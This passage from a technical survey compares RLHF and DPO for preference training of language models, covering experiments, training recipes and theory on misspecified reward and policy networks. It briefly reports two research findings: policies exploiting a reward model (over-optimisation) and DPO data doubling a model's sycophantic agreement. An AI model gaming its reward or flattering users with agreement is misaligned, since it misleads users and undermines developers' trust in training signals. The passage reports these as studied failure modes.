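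However, the summaries also came from different sources. The human-labelled pairs contained summaries from a variety of other models, whereas the reward model labelled summaries from the policy itself. In another experiment the researchers sampled all the original pairs from the fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o label them. Offline DPO then won 56.8% of comparisons and the reward-model version 58.8%, which cut the latter's lead from 6.4 points to 2.0. Much of the original lead may therefore have come from using the policy's own summaries.

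Training the DPO policy for another round on its own summaries, labelled by a reward model, raised its win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models help even when the data is narrow. They did not run a second pass of offline DPO on these pairs, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Another experiment tested whether more samples make a good policy easier to find, as extra starting numbers make a Sudoku easier to solve. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates only from 56.1% to 56.6% and from 60.8% to 61.2%. This counts against the Sudoku explanation and shows that being able to use unlabelled prompts does not always help much.

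The most direct evidence that rewards are easier to learn came from comparing scorers. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences better than the same network when its score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. Adding the reference model, as DPO does, made the predictions worse still. The scorers ranked in the same order when the researchers used them to pick the best of up to 25 summaries.

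A small reward model was also enough for this task. One with 1.4 billion parameters picked summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model as large as the policy did, but making the policy larger improved the summaries. This suggests that judging short summaries is fairly simple, though other tasks may be harder to judge. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the larger reward model was much better at picking answers on a wider range of benchmarks.

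### Tasks where the advantage shrinks

If RLHF does better because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried to make them equally hard by asking for two-word summaries. A policy that chooses a single token can be computed directly from the rewards, and writing two words is close to that case. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of training with reward-model labels raised this only to 23.2%.

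They also made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. Memorising the references would let a scorer judge perfectly, but it would also let a policy write perfect summaries. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round with reward-model labels scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

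Both results fit the prediction, though the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. The reward model was not given the reference summaries, so it may just have been inaccurate, and no method gains much from an inaccurate reward model. The two-word test is more convincing because the reward model's task was easier and it still added little.

The claim about needing fewer pairs has less support. In the 2025 preprint, Swamy and colleagues report that the gap between the methods stayed roughly constant as they trained on smaller fractions of the data. Under their explanation, the gap should eventually close as the number of pairs grows, and they suggest that the dataset was far too small for that. The result counts against the opposite prediction, that RLHF should do worst relative to DPO when pairs are scarce.

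### PPO against DPO on dialogue and code

The main early comparison is *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues gave a small theoretical counterexample to DPO and tested the methods on two dialogue datasets, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models, and on two sets of competitive programming problems, using Code Llama models of up to 34 billion parameters.

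They also tested iterated DPO, which is online DPO done in rounds. The labels came from a learned reward model for dialogue and from test cases for code. The table shows results for Llama 2 on dialogue and the largest Code Llama on code.

| Test | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue data: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
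| SafeRLHF: safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF: helpfulness relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, interview problems | 10.1% | not tested | 9.3% | 18.0% |
| APPS, competition problems | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures are the share of problems solved with five attempts. For CodeContests, the policy generated 1,000 programs per problem, of which ten were submitted after screening with the public tests.

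On the Anthropic data, human raters preferred PPO's answers to DPO's by 45% to 29%, and the rest were ties. PPO's margin over iterated DPO was smaller, at 38% to 33%. Iterated DPO, which used a learned reward model to label new answers, also closed about three-fifths of the gap in score between DPO and PPO. This part of PPO's lead therefore supports using a reward model or new answers, not PPO itself.

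On SafeRLHF, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time when it started from a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Xu and colleagues raised DPO's rate to 95.8% by fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from SafeRLHF and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly concludes from other experiments that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to the quality of its data.

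The programming experiments, which seem to provide the strongest evidence for RLHF, used no learned reward model. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise. The results show that PPO can make good use of a checkable reward, but they give little evidence about whether developers should train a reward model on preferences. The benefit of PPO also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved by the fine-tuned model it started from.

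### How much PPO's lead depends on tuning

DPO's defenders can reply that PPO beats DPO only after a lot of tuning. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, matched or beat PPO, and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists PPO's sensitivity to its settings among its drawbacks.

Xu and colleagues' own results support this reply for code. They started with a basic version of PPO and added three changes:

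- They rescaled the advantages within each batch.
- They increased the batch size from 64 to 512.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the policy, by giving it a moving average of the policy's weights.

Basic PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned model, so a developer who stopped at this version would have concluded that PPO was harmful. Rescaling the advantages raised the score to 38.1%, the larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4%.

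On the Anthropic dialogue data, the same three changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, but even basic PPO scored higher than both versions of DPO. Poor tuning of DPO does not seem to explain the result, since Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for it and found that changing $\beta$ made little difference to its score. However, they trained PPO for longer, with five passes through the data compared with two for DPO.

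*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a smaller advantage. It compared the methods on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs and starting model for both. PPO had the higher average score on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. With a newer Llama 3 model, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also concludes that carefully tuned PPO with an explicit reward model can outperform DPO.

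PPO's results also depend on the reward model, though a bigger one does not always help much. On UltraFeedback, DPO averaged 61.0, PPO with a reward model the same size as the policy averaged 62.2, and PPO with one about five times larger averaged 62.8. Most of the gain from the larger reward model came from maths. DPO can outperform PPO when the policy can exploit the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO outperformed ordinary PPO and attributes this to PPO's over-optimisation of its reward model.

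## The case that data and sampling matter more

Some of the comparisons so far changed the training data along with the method. When Swamy and colleagues drew the labelled pairs from the starting policy instead of from other models, most of the reward model's lead disappeared. Some researchers conclude that the reward model matters less than which outputs are in the pairs, how good the labels are, and whether the outputs come from the current policy. Lambert tells his students that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, Song (2026) treats preference training as pipeline design. Developers decide how to generate candidate outputs, who judges them and how to turn the judgements into a training signal, and these choices limit how much the loss function can improve the model.

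### Better data compared with a better algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that the choice of preference dataset affected benchmark scores more than the choice between DPO and PPO. It used DPO to train Tülu 2 separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8 across the benchmarks. The best dataset raised this to 61.0 and the worst lowered it to 51.5. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 0.7 points on average.

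That contrast exaggerates the importance of data, because the 14 datasets also differ in size and include two unusual ones from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on chatbots' answers. Training on those votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one dataset and 58.1 with the other, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. A fairer comparison uses the five datasets that the researchers used with both algorithms. They cut four of these to the same size, and the fifth, from Chatbot Arena, was smaller.

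| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO. Moving from StackExchange to UltraFeedback adds 4.3 points with DPO and 4.9 with PPO, and DPO on UltraFeedback beats PPO on any other dataset. A developer who can improve only one thing should probably improve the data, though PPO still adds a little.

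More pairs did not necessarily mean better results. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, did as well as Anthropic's dataset with 159,000. In both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, annotators rate each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness, and the average of those ratings determines which answer is preferred. Using UltraFeedback's single overall rating instead lowered the policy's average score from 61.0 to 60.3. Better labelling of the same collection of answers therefore added 0.7 points, the same as the average gain from PPO.

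The best datasets added more than 8 points in truthfulness and instruction following, but no dataset changed factual knowledge by more than about a point. Good data can also depend on a learned judge, since a language model produced UltraFeedback's ratings.

### How online DPO works

All 14 datasets were fixed before training began. Online DPO instead creates new pairs as the policy changes. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version called online AI feedback, which repeats a short cycle:

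1. The current policy writes two outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. A language model acting as judge picks the better output in each pair.
3. The training program computes the DPO loss on these pairs and updates the policy.
4. The updated policy writes the outputs for the next batch.

Suppose the starting policy often produces rambling answers. Many of the first pairs will contrast a rambling answer with a concise one, and training on them will make rambling rarer. Later pairs, sampled from the updated policy, will then mostly contrast answers that differ in some other way, such as accuracy. A fixed dataset would keep supplying examples of rambling after the policy had stopped producing them.

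People could label the new pairs, but they would have to keep up with the training run. One experiment in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* ran for 1,500 updates with about 31 prompts each, or some 47,000 pairs. Developers therefore usually use a reward model or an AI judge. Online DPO removes PPO and its value network, but it often needs the separate scorer that DPO was meant to eliminate.

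If the scorer is a reward model trained on older pairs, it has to judge unfamiliar outputs, as in RLHF. An AI judge needs no training on those pairs but has its own biases. Song reports that such judges favour longer answers, answers from their own family of models, and whichever answer comes first. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) considers it a bottleneck to ask an AI judge only which answer is better. It has the judge give a score instead, which means the method is again optimising an explicit reward.

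### Why fresh outputs help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why online training usually does better. They used four sets of human comparisons, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which predicts the better of two outputs, and later used the same model instead of people to judge the finished policies.

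The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label outputs from the current policy. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss, so the comparison did not involve PPO.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The online policies generally won more comparisons at each level of divergence, and their peak performance was higher on all four tasks. Poor tuning of the offline policies is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

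Another possible explanation is that online training covers more of the outputs that matter. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a theorem that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers the outputs of every candidate policy, whereas online methods need coverage only of the best policy's outputs.

To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and used them for offline training. With the pairs in their original order, the offline run repeats the online run exactly, because it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the policy trained on the same outputs and labels but did little better than with ordinary offline data on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, shuffled data recovered much of the gap between offline and online training. A small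 amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need to be only roughly up to date.

The shuffling experiment is strong evidence that sampling matters separately from the scorer. The shuffled dataset contained all the preference model's judgements of new outputs, but those judgements were of little use when they no longer matched what the policy was currently generating. A learned scorer is therefore not enough, though the experiment doesn't show that it is unnecessary, because the researchers needed a preference model to produce the online data.

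Timing may matter less with a different loss or larger policies. When simple imitation of each winning output replaced the IPO loss, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of the three tasks in that test. Ordinary offline data caught up more slowly.

Training on higher-quality outputs did not solve the problem. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the finished online policies, which wrote much better answers, and labelled them with the large preference model. An offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one output came from the starting model, probably because training could then correct outputs that the policy was likely to write.

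The experiments also showed that a policy can become better at telling good outputs from bad ones without becoming better at writing. The researchers used each policy's implicit reward to predict which output was preferred in each of the original pairs. These predictions were correct 60% to 70% of the time for offline policies and no better than chance for online policies, yet the online policies wrote better outputs. Offline training often learned the right ranking while making both outputs less likely, which the loss permits.

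### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the offline and online labels came from different preference models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* avoids this complication by using the same scorer throughout. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and varied how often the model that generated the outputs received the latest weights. In offline DPO it kept its initial weights, in online DPO it received new weights after every update, and in semi-online DPO it received them less often, for example after every 10 updates.

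For open-ended requests, a publicly available reward model scored several answers, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. For maths problems, a program checked each final answer against the known solution, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and GPT-4o's scores on two tests of open-ended answers.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
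|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 updates) | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Going from offline to online DPO added 23 points on AlpacaEval, while online DPO and GRPO were within 4 points of each other on every test. On maths, refreshing the weights as rarely as every 100 updates still matched online DPO, but the same interval made training unstable on open-ended requests. Neither pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one nor combining the DPO and GRPO losses made a substantial difference.

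These results most clearly support the view that sampling matters more than the loss function. They fit Xu and colleagues' finding that iterated DPO closed much of the gap between DPO and PPO on dialogue. They cannot show whether a developer could do without a scorer, because every run used one, and the reward model labelled even the offline pairs for open-ended requests.

The choice of scorer still mattered. Online DPO on open-ended requests alone, scored by the reward model, reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt, with the appropriate scorer for each, gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

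### How sampling changes the result of training

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data is unlimited, the frequency with which each pair appears does not affect DPO's ideal policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied what happens when real preferences don't fit that model. They concentrated on IPO, whose ideal policy uses win rates in place of rewards:

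$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{w_\mu(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $w_\mu(x,y)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to an output drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that supplied the pairs. Changing the source of the pairs changes these win rates and therefore the policy.

Suppose that people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If the pairs draw equally on all three outputs, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 60%, because B beats C so often. With a reference model that gives all three outputs equal probability, IPO would then make B the most likely output, even though people prefer A to both B and C. A would be the most likely output only if C made up less than a quarter of the samples.

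Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts the overall favourite first for every possible set of preferences. But for any particular set that has an overall favourite, some distribution does, and one way to construct it is to sample good outputs more often. This is an argument for using a policy's own outputs once the policy is reasonably good.

Sampling good outputs more often can also widen the gaps in probability between them and make the policy's outputs less varied. This effect can build up over several rounds of training. If preferences are consistent and developers replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, the policy eventually produces only its top-ranked output. Keeping some weight on the original reference model prevents complete collapse to one output, though the policy may still come close.

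Another problem is that cyclic preferences can keep the policy from settling. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and every pair comes from the current policy. With a fixed, neutral reference model, the policy never settles if $\beta$ is below about 0.058. If developers replace the reference model every round, the policy never settles at any $\beta$. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing in older data, using a stronger KL penalty, or staying closer to a fixed reference model. They reach similar conclusions about DPO.

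Simulations of training tested the theory on preferences derived from human ratings in HelpSteer, with four answers per prompt. The simulations did not train any language models, and each round jumped straight to the ideal policy, which real training does not do. The analysis therefore shows what could go wrong with repeated online training, but not how often it does.

### Checkable rewards and combined recipes

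Developers can use DPO for one stage of training and reinforcement learning for a later one. The later stage now often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as replacing RLHF's learned reward model with a fixed rule. RLVR trains the policy on fresh outputs, but it only works where a program can check the result, such as the final answer to a maths problem.

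The influential Tülu 3 recipe (2024) has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. According to Lambert, the DPO data included some outputs from the model being trained, which helped DPO adjust the kind of text the model would actually write. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports on models trained with the same sequence. DPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 56.6 to 62.0. The developers then used checkable rewards for maths problems and for instructions where a program could verify that the model had complied.

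*Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the three stages. It reports that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what fine-tuning could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. An Interconnects article by a member of the team, also titled *Olmo 3*, calls DPO "highly iterable, cheap, and stable".

About half of Olmo 3's preference pairs did not need a judge. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took the winning answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the losing one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This approach, called delta learning, rests on the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either is. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from longer conversations.

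Delta learning seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that a larger contrast between outputs did not help unless one output came from the starting policy. Lambert's account may explain the discrepancy. He thinks DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, where the model has already learned from many other models' outputs, so text from those models may be more familiar to it.

The Olmo pairs also had an unwanted effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the delta-learning pairs led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

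Good pairs can also fail for technical reasons. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that at first became less accurate after DPO on a set of Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and its developers suspected that the mechanisms for spreading work evenly among the subnetworks were causing the problem. After they switched these mechanisms off during DPO, training improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

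Other developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning:

- DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both alternate imitation with reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), which does not list a DPO stage for either.
- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training with checkable rewards on many tasks at once, followed by a separate stage for software engineering, where outputs take much longer to generate. RLHF comes after both, to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of interaction.
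- In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a large language model trained as a reward model compares every pair of fresh outputs for each prompt. The developers wanted to make sure that the training signal was of high quality.
- *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) instead starts with an offline stage that includes DPO, using pairs labelled by whether the answer was correct, and then moves on to several rounds of reinforcement learning.

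Image developers have also settled on combining DPO with GRPO, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

Published recipes show what developers found useful, but they usually change too many things at once to show which stage produced the gains. Lambert thinks that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance.

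Newer recipes use different approaches. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) follows fine-tuning with DPO and uses a separate set of pairs for each model size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a stage after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which the model learns from several specialised teachers while writing its own outputs. *Limite 1B* (2026), from November, starts with long training on another model's outputs and a short DPO run. It then alternates reinforcement learning with brief fine-tuning stages, which add particular abilities that reinforcement learning then improves. The developers chose this sequence partly because they considered it essential for good performance that a model train on its own outputs, which the base model had never done.

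## When the two methods should produce the same model

Comparing published recipes cannot isolate the effect of choosing RLHF or DPO, but a theoretical analysis can hold everything else fixed. If both methods have unlimited preference comparisons, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training always finds the best solution, any difference between the final policies must come from what the networks can represent.

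Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same policy when the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. Shi and colleagues drop that condition. They judge each policy by the objective that both methods share, the average true reward minus the KL penalty. They then ask whether either network is misspecified, meaning that the reward model cannot represent the true reward or the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy.

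### Four cases with unlimited data

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Both methods reach the ideal policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the reward model and the policy network are both expressive enough, the reward model recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning then finds the ideal policy. The DPO loss is lowest at the same policy, because that is where the implicit reward matches the true one.

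A small example shows what goes wrong when the policy is too limited to represent the ideal one. A prompt has three possible outputs. A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each output a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $x$, between −4 and 4, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1. The sign of $x$ determines whether the policy favours A or B. No value of $x$ can produce the ideal policy, which favours A and B equally over C.

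RLHF learns the correct rewards and looks for the best policy available. At $x=4$ the policy writes A 86.7% of the time, B 1.6% and C 11.7%. It neglects B, but it writes C much less often than the reference model does, and its value on the shared objective is 9.93, compared with 8 for the reference model. ($x=-4$ is equally good, with A and B swapped.)

DPO leaves the policy at $x=0$, which is the reference model. People choose A over B half the time, which pulls $x$ towards zero. They nearly always choose A over C, which pulls $x$ in the positive direction, and they choose B over C just as often, which pulls it equally in the negative direction.

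The two methods disagree because they respond to different errors. For a pair of outputs, let $\Delta r$ be the true difference in reward and $\Delta\hat r$ the difference in implicit reward. With the correct reward model, RLHF adjusts the policy in proportion to

$$\Delta r-\Delta\hat r,$$

averaged over pairs from the current policy. DPO adjusts it in proportion to

$$\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r),$$

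averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If the policy can make every error zero, both methods stop in the same place. Otherwise each has to compromise, and they compromise differently.

Online DPO can use pairs from the current policy, which removes one of the differences from RLHF. Shi and colleagues also consider PILAF, a sampling scheme that partly offsets the flattening effect of $\sigma$ by favouring pairs whose implicit rewards are far apart. They prove that online DPO with PILAF nearly follows RLHF's gradient when the implicit reward is already close to correct and the rewards are not too large. However, fresh samples do not always close the gap between the methods, and in the example online DPO with PILAF still ends at $x=0$. Once $x$ moves away from zero, A and B have the most widely separated implicit rewards, so PILAF keeps supplying comparisons between them, and these pull $x$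 back.

Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. Suppose the policy can be any distribution but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The same conflicting comparisons now lead the reward model to give all three outputs the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no reason to favour any output, so RLHF returns the reference model. DPO reaches the ideal policy, which divides nearly all its probability between A and B and has a value of 11.59. A reward model much smaller than the policy might be restricted in a similar way. Shi and colleagues point to InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

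When both networks are too weak, each method can be seen as producing the best available policy for a reward, which is explicit in RLHF and implicit in DPO. The result then depends on which reward is the better guide. If both networks can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO still perform equally well. Otherwise either method can do better, as Shi and colleagues show with constructed examples. In one, A and B have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, but the reward model can only rank A above C and C above B. Although it is wrong about B, it gives a policy worth 0.729, compared with 0.667 for DPO. In another, a more expressive reward model makes RLHF worse because it learns differences in reward that are twice as large as they should be, though the loss is less than 0.00001. The examples show that neither method is always better, but they do not show how often either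 would be.

Online DPO can also beat both offline DPO and RLHF when the two networks are equally limited. Suppose that the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, and that the policy can again adjust only the number $x$. Offline DPO settles at about $x=1.5$, with a value of 15.6, because comparisons between B and C keep $x$ low. As online DPO raises $x$, the policy writes B less often and those comparisons become rare, so $x$ reaches 4 and the value rises to 20.3. This comparison favours online DPO because it receives true preference labels for its new outputs, while RLHF keeps its original reward model. Developers who could collect those labels could also use them to retrain the reward model.

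### Checks on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset. They used an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, repeating each experiment with three random seeds.

Shi and colleagues used the true scorer as the adequate reward model. For the weak one, they trained a reward model with every layer frozen except the last block and the output layer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were weak. They attribute the result with both weak to an especially weak reward model.

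In a test where both networks were adequate, the researchers multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale increased, although the two methods have the same ideal policy. Large rewards push preference probabilities close to 0 or 1, where it is hard to infer the size of a reward difference from them. A reward difference of 6 gives a preference probability of 99.75%, and doubling it to 12 adds only about 0.25 percentage points.

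The results fit the theory, but the models were small and the researchers created the weaknesses artificially. They also gave RLHF the true scorer, so the results don't show developers whether a reward model trained on their own preference pairs would be good enough.

Older experiments do not always fit the four cases either. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's better result on the film-review task in the original DPO paper to PPO's weak reward model, but this cannot explain why DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO was trained on the true scores.

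### Does the equality depend on the reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equality has a hidden condition even when both networks are adequate. In their view, the methods optimise the same objective only if the ideal RLHF policy makes the preferred output of every pair more likely than the other one. The KL penalty can prevent this. The log-odds of the two outputs under the ideal policy are

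$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred output a probability of 0.05 and the other output 0.5, the preferred output's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reference model's log-odds for the preferred output are −2.30, and the reward difference divided by $\beta$ adds 2, so the ideal log-odds are −0.30. The other output is therefore still about 1.35 times as likely as the preferred one.

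With full Bradley–Terry data, DPO reaches exactly the same point. People choose the better output 73% of the time, and the DPO loss on those labels is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1. The log-odds must therefore rise by $1/0.5=2$, from −2.30 to −0.30.

The condition is therefore unnecessary. DPO's derivation links the difference in reward to the change in log-odds from the reference model, and the log-odds can increase without becoming positive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also favours the worse output in such cases, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

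The argument that DPO has a different goal relies on a loss in which the preferred output wins every comparison. Real datasets can look like this, because many pairs have only one label. DPO then keeps raising the log-odds past −0.30 and eventually past 0, which overshoots the policy that RLHF would produce with the true reward. An unregularised reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same problem.

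Yang and colleagues also worry that DPO training could stop too soon. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model's log-odds but still favour the worse output. In the example, this space covers log-odds between −2.30 and 0, which includes the ideal policy for the shared objective. They argue that a policy can get stuck there because the gradients shrink. The weight on a pair's update starts at one half, however badly the reference model ranks the pair. In the example, it is still 0.24 when the two outputs become equally likely. If the reference model favoured the worse output by 1,000 to 1, the weight at that point would be only 0.03. Training could then be very slow, though the update would still point in the right direction.

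These criticisms apply to the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Developers who want the preferred output to be more likely than the rejected one need a different objective, such as Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a term that rewards the policy for ranking each pair correctly. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. The extra term seems useful, but the results do not include an RLHF policy, so they do not show that DPO and RLHF would have differed.

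### When the policy cannot match the true reward

A policy that is too weak poses a more serious threat to the equality. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse this case by treating DPO as an attempt to estimate the true reward. The policy can express only certain implicit rewards, and with unlimited Bradley–Terry data DPO chooses the one that minimises

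$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_{\text{implicit}}(y\succ y')\big).$$

Here $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two outputs, and the KL term measures how far the predicted preference is from the true one. If the policy can express the true reward, the minimum is zero, and DPO finds the RLHF policy for any mix of comparisons that determines the differences in reward. This confirms the calculation for Yang and colleagues' case. If the policy cannot express the true reward, some errors remain, and the counts determine which ones.

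Gopalan and colleagues' example uses the same kind of one-number policy as before, but with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The reference model again gives each output a probability of one third. The figures below are for $\beta=10$ with no limit on $x$.

| Training | Probability of B, the best output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and C | 30.1% | 1.968 |
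| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 34.8% | 2.014 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between A and B | 35.0% | 2.017 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 35.1% | 2.018 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns to make A more likely than C. This policy can make A more likely only by making B less likely. B is the best output, so the average reward falls below that of the reference model. This happens even though every label is consistent with the true reward, the data is unlimited and the reference model covers every output.

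The changes in the table are small because a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues' general proofs also assume a large $\beta$, but this example works for any value. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO trained almost entirely on comparisons of A with C would nearly always write A, for an average reward of about 2, while RLHF would nearly always write B, for an average close to 3.

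The failure occurs only when the policy is weak and the comparisons are unevenly distributed, since DPO came close to RLHF when each comparison appeared equally often. Many preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, which is the most uneven distribution possible for that prompt, although errors may average out across prompts. The earlier result that DPO's ideal policy does not depend on how often each pair appears therefore holds only if the policy can express the true reward.

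Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. During training, it adds a free parameter to the implicit reward of each output to account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot represent. A penalty limits these parameters to reward changes that would not alter the best RLHF policy, at least when $\beta$ is large.

In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward gives 0, 1 and −1 for A, B and C. AuxDPO can write these as the sum of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, and 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which the free numbers supply. The free numbers then account for A's lead over C, so comparisons between A and C no longer push the policy towards A.

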